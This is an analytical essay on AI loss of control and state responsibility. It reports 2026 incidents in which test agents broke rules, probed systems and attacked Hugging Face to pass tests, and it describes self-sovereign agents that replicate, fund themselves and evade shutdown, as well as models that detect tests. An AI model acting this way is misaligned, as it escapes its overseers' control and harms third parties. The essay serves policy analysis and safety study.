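One reading is that companies designed their tests badly and supervised them carelessly. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI seem to have involved quite different control failures, and that none happened in ordinary commercial use. All happened in tests with reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions. California's lawsuit similarly alleges that inadequate safeguards at OpenAI made the attack foreseeable.

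OpenAI's own figures support this reading. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company that gives thousands of persistent agents impossible tasks and several days to work on them should expect some to try to get around the rules. It could remove much of the temptation fairly easily by screening out impossible tasks and rewarding agents that report they are stuck.

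But bad tests cannot be the whole explanation. The ExploitGym instructions were clear, and the agents went to great lengths to get around them. AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved when a legitimate solution was available. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, and found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common during the run. It thinks that training reinforced the probing. A better test would have given the agents fewer chances to act on these habits, but it would not have removed the habits. Ordinary customers also sometimes set impossible tasks, usually by accident.

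The other reading is that these incidents were early signs of loss of control. One of the investigators from METR and Redwood, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes it as evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI has some incentive to describe it this way, since a new global danger sounds better than a failure to act on what its own staff had seen in May, but the transcripts support the description.

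The two readings are more compatible than they look. California can argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack only if agents are prone to doing things nobody told them to do. Negligence explains why the agents had the opportunity and why it took so long to stop them, but not why they used it as they did. Australia's national cyber security centre seems to have accepted that the agents' behaviour is a problem in itself. It has issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, where misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

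Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". Reuters wrote of "rogue" agents and Smalley and Greig of models "going rogue", while AISI preferred "unsanctioned" and OpenAI "misaligned". A rogue agent can mean one that acts without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for it. In that sense the word fits all these cases, and it leaves open who is to blame and whether the agent has a mind. It also doesn't imply that the agents were independent. They ran on their owners' computers and at their owners' expense, unlike a self-sovereign agent. In many headlines, though, the word does suggest a mind in rebellion and draws attention away from the company that left the agents unsupervised.

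### Could the agents have kept going?

Before the July attack, METR had assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

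The four companies took part voluntarily. Each could redact information about itself and could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. Any bias in the assessment probably favours the companies.

The events of July fit METR's conclusion fairly well. OpenAI had launched the ExploitGym agents itself and only their joint project was unauthorised, so they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense. The attack had 700 participants, which made the project larger than the word "small" suggests, but it was fragile. It faded when most of the runs stopped, so the agents had probably not set up anything elsewhere that could continue without them. METR expected that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months.

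In June 2026 METR also said that it knew of no egregious bid for long-term power by an AI system outside artificial scenarios. That statement probably still holds after the July attack. The agents collected credentials and administrator rights, and 66 of the 100 whose motives the investigators had labelled showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, but the evidence suggests that they wanted these things mainly to pass a test. Some ended their own runs to help the others, which a system trying to preserve itself would be unlikely to do. However, a group can gain power while its members make sacrifices. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

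The attack did make the qualification "outside artificial scenarios" harder to apply. Sceptics could once discount alarming behaviour in a test by arguing that nothing outside the test was at stake. ExploitGym was an artificial test, but the agents took real data from a real company, Hugging Face. They also gained administrator-level access at two companies while apparently seeking little more than a passing score, so the lack of any bid for long-term power is less reassuring than it seemed in June.

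## Could a state use force to stop AI agents that nobody controls?

A state could usually stop such agents by force if it knew where they were running. AI runs on physical machines, and almost every machine is on some state's territory. A court can order the owner to switch the machine off, and if the owner refuses, police or soldiers can cut the power. Even an agent that can get past a firewall cannot physically stop them. This argument draws on Max Weber's definition of the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. A clever program does not obviously threaten that monopoly.

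The argument holds for the attack on Hugging Face. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the agents never left OpenAI's computers. They did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, as agents trying to survive a shutdown might have done. As a last resort, someone could have unplugged the right machines. Ball therefore calls these agents rogue but not sovereign.

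A government can also take a model out of service without sending anyone to a data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a US export-control directive, in force in July, that required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In practice this disabled the models for every customer. This is strong evidence for the state-centric view, since one order withdrew two leading models. But the order worked because a single company held the weights and obeyed. It was also imprecise, since it was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too.

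### Agents without an owner

The shutdown argument is weaker when there is no company to obey the order. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper by Qu, Zhao and colleagues including the computer scientist Dawn Song, describes agents that would create this problem. According to the paper's project page, such an agent might continue running even if its original operator disappeared. Ball takes four characteristics of these agents from this work, each of which would deprive a government of something it normally relies on.

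| Characteristic | What the agent can do | What a government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Decide for itself what to do | An operator to whom it can give orders |
| Resource autonomy | Obtain and pay for compute | The option of cutting off the owner's money |
| Distributed presence | Move its weights and software between providers | A single plug to pull |
| Adaptive capability | Change its behaviour and make new tools | Confidence that a block will work twice |

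The idea reached a wider audience in November 2026 through *Sovereign Agents*, a report by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) describes the report's concern as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, gives a longer summary. Hayum and colleagues call an agent "persistent" if it runs outside human control but has a fixed goal that it could finish, and "sovereign" if it pursues its own survival indefinitely.

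At a minimum, a sovereign agent in this sense must be able to keep itself hosted and revise its own goals. Five further abilities would make it much more dangerous: acquiring resources, spreading as a distributed population, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. Hermes, an agent that runs unattended on a home server, grades itself against this list. It fails the hosting test because a person pays the electricity bill. It passes the goals test, though only in a very weak sense, because it had recently edited its own job description. Many agents could probably pass the goals test this way, so hosting is the harder of the two minimum requirements.

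None of the 2026 incidents that the CNAS report cites involved a sovereign agent. They include escapes during security tests that Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed, and the better-known cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hayum and colleagues still write that "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Their definition requires an agent to want to survive, but an agent without that desire, pursuing a mundane, finite goal, would be just as hard to switch off if it had its own money and enough copies.

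Ball goes further and calls self-sovereign agents inevitable. Ball argues that developers will create the necessary abilities anyway, because some are useful to paying customers and others result from making models better at long tasks. It may also be rational for an agent with a long-term objective to protect its money, compute and copies, since losing them would prevent it from reaching that objective. These are good reasons to expect agents capable of operating independently, but weaker reasons to expect that many will, and Ball admits that doing so may not be very profitable.

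### Finding every copy and living with the damage

Suppose a government has a 99% chance of finding any particular copy of an agent, and that each search succeeds or fails independently. If there are 20 copies, it has about a four in five chance of finding them all. If there are 1,000, the chance is about one in 23,000, and on average ten copies survive. Real searches would not be independent, because a method that finds one copy will probably find others like it. Still, a government that has to find every copy needs a much better method than one that only has to find most.

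People have already copied the weights of open-weight models many times, so an agent that uses one needs somewhere to run but does not need to escape from a laboratory. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), an academic paper with the same title as the CNAS report, describes networks that pay volunteers in cryptocurrency for the use of their hardware. Some agents on these networks run inside a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. On one platform, Spore.fun, agents can create new agents, and the person who launches an agent cannot shut it down alone.

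Hu and Rong call such agents "non-terminable", which overstates their argument that no *single* party can end them. A volunteer who cannot see inside the sealed part of a chip can still unplug the computer, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that the data centres and cables remain under national jurisdiction. But the government would not know which computers to unplug. Hu and Rong discuss the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority and control. In those terms, a government may have undisputed legal authority over every machine within its borders but no control over the ones it cannot identify.

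Agents running on machines abroad are harder to stop, because another government has to cooperate. American officials have long accused Russia of sheltering ransomware gangs, whose members are people it could arrest. A government might likewise tolerate an agent that mostly harmed its enemies, or might even have built it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) treats fully autonomous cyberweapons as a neglected route to loss of control. A state that lost control of such a weapon would have to admit releasing it before it could ask others for help.

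Some people would also protect the agents. Ball reports meeting people, a few of them well resourced, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. Others would have money at stake. The researcher Andy Ayrey created an AI system called Truth Terminal as an art experiment. It ran a popular social media account and obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a related cryptocurrency that was briefly valued at $1 billion, and its holders had a reason to keep Truth Terminal running.

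Force can still help under these conditions. A government that destroyed 990 of 1,000 copies would gain time, and the surviving copies would still have to pay for their compute.

### The cost of staying alive

Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, which is why worms can spread so widely. Large AI models are expensive to run, and Ball calls this cost the only limit on self-replication built into the technology, while people would have to devise most of the others.

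Suppose a model needs eight AI chips and each rents for $2 an hour. Running one copy would cost $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year. Andreessen's $50,000 would pay for about 130 days. A model with a trillion weights might need 16 chips, which would double the cost. But one copy can run many agents at once, so the cost per agent is lower.

An agent must earn or steal this money, or else steal the compute. To multiply, it needs a surplus. If a copy brings in $210,000 a year, it has $70,000 left over, enough to run a second copy for half a year. If it brings in $130,000, it eventually has to stop.

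These costs fall as models become more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold each year. The cost of running one may fall more slowly, so the table also includes a threefold fall.

| Years from now | Yearly cost, falling threefold a year | Yearly cost, falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| 1 | $47,000 | $23,000 |
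| 2 | $16,000 | $3,900 |
| 3 | $5,200 | $650 |

On either assumption, an agent that today needs the income of a successful business to keep running would soon need no more than the income from a modest part-time job. But it would face much tougher competition for work, because anyone can run the same model at the same cost and offer the same work. That competition should push the price of the work down towards the running cost. For this reason, Ball expects agents doing freelance jobs online to earn little more than they need to keep running.

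The money in a victim's bank account does not shrink when models get cheaper, so falling costs favour agents that steal over agents that work. Ball also expects some agents to find embarrassing secrets in large datasets and make money from them. But the table holds capability fixed while defenders keep improving, so a model that could rob a bank's customers this year may fail against the bank's software in three years.

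An agent can also survive running out of money, because its weights can be stored on a disk at very little cost until someone, or another agent, starts it again. Running costs therefore limit how much agents can do at any one time more than how long they can last.

### Money, identity and liability

Because agents need to buy compute, a government can pressure whoever sells it to them. This would be slower than force, but the government would not need to know where every copy is. Ball proposes giving agents permanent identifiers, roughly like Social Security numbers. Most of these identifiers would lead back to a responsible person. Self-sovereign agents would have their own, so if one committed a crime, banks and cloud companies could freeze its assets and refuse its business.

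Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents because it would leave even harmless ones with no way to survive except crime, much as drug prohibition leaves the drug trade to criminals. The argument has some merit, but just as drug dealers find banks willing to take their money, an agent could get around the scheme by finding a person willing to lend it a name. The system would also have to identify people without ending anonymous speech, which Ball wants to preserve. Nobody has yet built such a system, and Ball doubts that the United States could.

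Many other proposals assume that an agent has an owner. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants the rules to start from the principle that someone owns each agent and answers for it. He compares AI agents to badly behaved small children, whose parents are responsible for setting boundaries. Bloomberg's *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) similarly recommends clearer liability, outside audits of laboratories' security and confidential reporting of serious incidents. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, published by Lieu's office.

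These are sensible ways to keep agents from becoming ownerless, and they would have applied to every incident in the previous section. They are much less useful once an agent has no owner, because punishing the person who released it does not stop it, and a switch in a developer's data centre has no effect on a copy somewhere else.

Hayum and colleagues also want Congress to make those who release sovereign agents liable for the harm the agents cause. For agents that are already loose, they suggest a partnership between government and industry modelled on the Conficker Working Group, which fought a computer worm in 2009. Hermes calls that the internet's finest hour, and the cooperation was impressive, but the group only contained the worm. Companies took over the internet addresses from which Conficker was meant to collect instructions, and the worm stayed on a great many computers for years,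 mostly idle. An agent that makes its own plans would not depend on instructions from its creators, so cutting it off from them would achieve far less.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The American research organisation RAND has used exercises to explore how officials might respond if prevention failed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. RAND designs these exercises for 10 to 16 players and two hours of play. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

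In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

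In the first turn, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

- China: the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move assertively to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- Terrorists: the United States should build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- A rogue AI agent: the United States should work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

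The players recognised that they could not do all of this. A government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for urgent help with network security. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

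Many players thought that existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the culprit was a rogue agent that had already spread as far as the scenario supposed. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could coordinate a large shutdown. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them foreign. Some players wanted physical switches inside the machines, since an agent might have compromised any switch that relied on software. In one run, players also realised that they might have no secure way to talk to the people whose help they needed.

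A role-played exercise can be reasonable evidence of how its players respond, but it is poor evidence about AI. RAND wrote the spread of the agents into the script, so the exercise cannot show that such a spread is possible or likely. Smith and colleagues say that they deliberately emphasized the risk of losing control. Nobody tested a real network, so any player's claim that a shutdown would fail was an opinion. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials. The exercise does show which questions people in this position ask first and where their plans conflict. It also suggests that the officials had no plan ready.

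The script may have made the players' task too easy by giving them a firm answer after a week about who was responsible. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for about two months, even though OpenAI had records of what its agents had done. If an agent has no owner, there may be no one who has such records.

Blaming the wrong state for an agent's actions could be disastrous. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, links self-sovereign AI to an old worry in nuclear strategy, that a third party might set off a war between two nuclear-armed states. Strategists have usually imagined that third party as a smaller state or a terrorist group with something to gain. An agent might start such a war without wanting to or understanding that it could. It would only have to do something that looked like an attack by China or the United States.

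### Measures of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, who also co-wrote the exercise, examines three options for a government if agents had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. A state could in principle carry out each one quickly and alone. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports the conclusion that none is reliable, and that all involve great uncertainty and could cause catastrophic collateral damage.

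The first option is to set off a nuclear explosion far above the ground. The resulting high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics over a wide area, including those in hospitals and power grids, and another nuclear power could mistake the explosion for the start of a war. The second is to shut down the global internet. This would be difficult because the internet has no central switch and routes traffic around broken connections, and copies of an agent could keep running inside disconnected data centres. The third, which sounds the least destructive, is to send specialised "tool AI" after the rogue agents. This AI would need to be very capable and have access to a great many computers, so its operators would have to be sure they could control it.

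The strongest military in the world could order the first of these tomorrow, but the available force is far too crude for the target. A government might reasonably decide to tolerate the agents instead.

AI agents would be much easier to stop early. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects them. It therefore recommends that developers agree in advance on how to escalate an incident and practise it regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and keep track of compute. OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, which supports this advice.

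A state may not have to destroy the agents if it can stop them from doing serious harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, according to which it is possible to "design practical safeguards" for American infrastructure even against a future superintelligence. Nobody can test this ambitious claim yet. But hardening avoids the problem that divided the players in Robot Insurgency, because it doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand can keep supplying its customers whether the attack came from Beijing or from an agent that nobody owns.

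## Are warnings of a larger loss of control speculative?

Warnings of a larger loss of control are speculative in the sense that no AI system has ever taken power from people in a way they could not reverse. The agents that misbehaved in 2026 did limited damage, and their owners could still shut them down. Sceptics also argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating how likely such a catastrophe is, and some add that AI companies profit from talking about it.

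### Estimates without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ask for the evidence behind forecasts of human extinction from AI before acting on them. A government would do the same if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years.

The usual evidence for a probability is a record of similar cases, called a reference class. For example, a car insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither is much help in estimating how likely people would be to lose control of a superintelligent system.

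A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their size grows. No comparable theory exists for a larger loss of control over AI, because the outcome depends on future technology and on how people govern it.

Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting and known mostly for their success with geopolitical questions. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of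 the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before their scores reliably showed that this one is worse. But they would need that many only if they answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. That is still a lot of questions, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

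Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging their answers does not remove this shared bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these numbers to justify restricting AI development, since a government must be able to justify its policies to the people they burden. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This is a sensible minimum, but a reader of the essay replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, but they have no reference class for that prediction either.

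### Evidence short of a catastrophe

A lack of precedent doesn't show that something won't happen, because every kind of event has a first time. Before August 1945, nobody had destroyed a city with a single bomb. But the same reasoning would support preparing for an alien landing, so people who warn of a larger loss of control also need some positive evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late, which makes indirect evidence more important.

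Some of that evidence comes from smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, which show that agents can choose their own targets and go unnoticed for weeks. Unlike with asteroid impacts, there is no known rule relating the frequency of small AI incidents to that of large ones. A company that suffers an embarrassing break-in will probably improve its security, which makes another less likely, but a more capable agent may avoid the mistakes that exposed its predecessors, which makes a serious break-in more likely.

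Experiments provide another kind of indirect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites models that can distinguish a test from real use, and models that exploit flaws in a test's scoring and learn to hide their plans to do so. It also notes progress in automating AI research, which could speed up a loss of control. But it found too little evidence to determine whether and how these abilities and tendencies would come to pose that danger. It also found that researchers lack detailed models of how the threat would unfold.

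Some steps of the argument are much more speculative than others. Researchers have observed agents breaking clear rules in large numbers. Expecting agents to become more capable means assuming that a years-long trend will continue. The claim that a future system would try to take control of a country, and succeed, is still conjecture.

Governments already prepare for speculative risks. For decades they have paid for submarines, bunkers and early-warning radar in case of a nuclear war between great powers, which has never happened and has no agreed probability. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed a statement, mentioned in AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), that asked the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Nuclear war is the closer comparison, since pandemics have happened many times.

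A sceptic can answer that governments know that nuclear weapons work and who owns them, whereas nobody has built an AI system that could defeat a state. This is a good reason to spend much less on preventing loss of control than on nuclear deterrence, but not a good reason to spend nothing.

### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most useful recent survey for comparing these dangers, asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks they were most concerned about "causing harm over the next 5 years (2025-2030)".

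| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

These experts ranked misuse first and power centralisation second. Power centralisation covers much of what people mean by state abuse, although companies can centralise power too. No category named after loss of control reached the top five. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with loss of control, but it also overlaps with misuse, because a skill such as hacking is as useful to a criminal as to a rogue AI agent.

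This ranking weakly supports the state-centric view. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received a 12.5% share, and even the leading one received only about twice that. The ranking also concerns harm by 2030, and an expert could reasonably expect misuse to do more harm by then but still consider loss of control the worse danger in the long run.

Researchers close to the technology worry about one route to loss of control, the automation of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, and 20 named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. A sample of 25 can't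 show what the whole field thinks, but it suggests that where researchers work affects what they expect.

People still most often quote an older and much larger survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 AI researchers. When asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean.

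Narayanan and Kapoor object that the researchers who didn't respond may think differently from those who did. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate them. The wording is a bigger problem for assessing warnings about loss of control, because it covers extinction from any use of AI. A researcher who feared only terrorists with an AI-designed virus could also have answered 5%.

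Selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a slightly altered version of the question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, some of them might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment rather than loss of control.

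AI researchers are only partly qualified to forecast a loss of control. They know more than most people about whether a model could learn to hide its plans. But a good forecast also requires judging whether rival governments would cooperate to stop it, and scholars of international relations know more about that.

### The warnings of Hinton and Christiano

Two well-known researchers gave much starker warnings at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Hinton said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because people design, train and own AI systems, and no animal has done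 this with a more intelligent animal.

Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. He told an audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military. Such a takeover would end the state's monopoly on force.

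Christiano has given several probabilities, and they refer to different things:

- Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.
- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for the next year, which was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".
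- Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that, within a year, misaligned AI stops people from living normally. This includes collateral damage, so it covers more than a takeover.

Christiano's reasons include the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month, and the agent in the British government's test that invented people to pressure a software maintainer. These are good reasons to worry more than before, but they don't justify the specific figure of 10%. As far as the published accounts show, that figure is a personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection fully applies to it.

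Christiano's account of how a government might fail is more useful to security scholars than his numbers. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano thinks an AI system could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. This is largely a claim about politics, so historians of coups and civil wars could help assess it without knowing anything about neural networks.

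### Do companies gain from the warnings?

Many sceptics suspect that the warnings serve the companies that build AI. O'Shaughnessy (2023) gave an example in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Congress in 2023, he proposed licences for powerful future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright, which concerned products that OpenAI was already selling. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House that year likewise applied only to models more powerful than any available. Talking about superintelligence made the companies look important and put little burden on them.

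The warnings of 2026 are less convenient for the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control AI systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the fear inside the laboratories was "not a marketing stunt", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that executives often tone down their fears when talking to the press.

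Wilkins argues that Christiano undermines his own position by sitting on the board of a leading AI company. But Constantin reports that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least months. A company looking for publicity would be unlikely to ask for such a pause. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that, when he joined the board, Christiano also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

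The warnings could still be self-interested. Signing a statement requires little sacrifice, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the leading companies. Even if all the signatories are sincere, they may share the bias that leads people into AI research. Their sincerity would be evidence that the warnings aren't marketing, but the probability of a larger loss of control would remain just as uncertain.

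### Comparing expected losses

A government has to divide its budget between dangers whether or not anyone can measure them, and the usual way to compare them is by expected loss. Suppose that AI misuse causes 50 serious events a year at $100 million each, or $5 billion a year. A loss-of-control catastrophe that cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, would have the same expected annual loss if its yearly probability were one in 20,000.

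The table applies some of the estimates above to the same $100 trillion loss. It spreads the tournament's figures evenly over the 78 years to 2100, which is a crude assumption.

| Estimate | Probability per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 0.005% | $5 billion |
| Median AI expert in the tournament | 0.04% | $39 billion |
| AI expert at the 75th percentile | 0.16% | $160 billion |
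| Christiano, for the next year | 10% | $10 trillion |

The median superforecaster's estimate is almost exactly at the break-even point. This is a problem for anyone who dismisses loss of control, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they trusted any of the forecasts, it would be those of the superforecasters. But the largest figure in the table is about 2,000 times the smallest, so the calculation has only turned a disagreement about probability into an equally large one about money. The tournament's question also covered extinction from misuse of AI, so not all of the forecast probability is for loss of control.

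The comparison also understates the risk from misuse, because it counts only ordinary misuse but takes the worst case of loss of control. Suppose an engineered pandemic would also cost $100 trillion and has a yearly probability of 0.1%. Its expected yearly loss is $100 billion, which raises the total for misuse to $105 billion. Loss of control would match that total at a yearly probability of 0.105%. The 50 ordinary events account for less than a twentieth of the misuse total, so the result depends mainly on which catastrophe is more likely, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

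Narayanan and Kapoor also object that arguments about extinction resemble Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, preventing it outweighs every other aim of government, however unlikely extinction is. A finite loss does not have this effect. At a yearly probability of one in a million, the $100 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million, the same as one of the 50 misuse events, and a government could reasonably ignore it.

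### Whose judgment has earned weight?

If the answer depends on a disputed probability, it would help to know who has forecast AI progress accurately before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

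Some of the errors were large. Most forecasters expected AI agents to be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. Agents reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

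This record weakens the case for preferring superforecasters' judgment on AI. A superforecaster who gave extinction a low probability because powerful AI seemed a long way off should now raise that probability. The record also weakens the common sceptical argument that people inside AI companies exaggerate what their systems will soon be able to do.

But Todd scored forecasts about capabilities and their commercial success, and a severe loss of control also requires inclination and opportunity. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance to sufficiently capable AI within ten years. If one puts inclination and opportunity at 50% each, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. If the other puts them at 5% each, it is 0.225%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100 even though they agree about capabilities, so benchmark scores couldn't show which forecaster is right.

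Forecasters have also been better at predicting some of AI's effects on society than its abilities. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. A sceptic could fairly say that a takeover is an effect on society, and that such effects have tended to come slowly. The leaders of AI companies have a further advantage in predicting capabilities, since they see unreleased models and decide what to build next. But they have shown no such foresight about control, as OpenAI learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face a week after the company had stopped them.

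Control is also harder to test than capability, because a model may be able to fake good behaviour but cannot fake a correct proof. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can realise they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Good safety test results may therefore become less informative as models improve.

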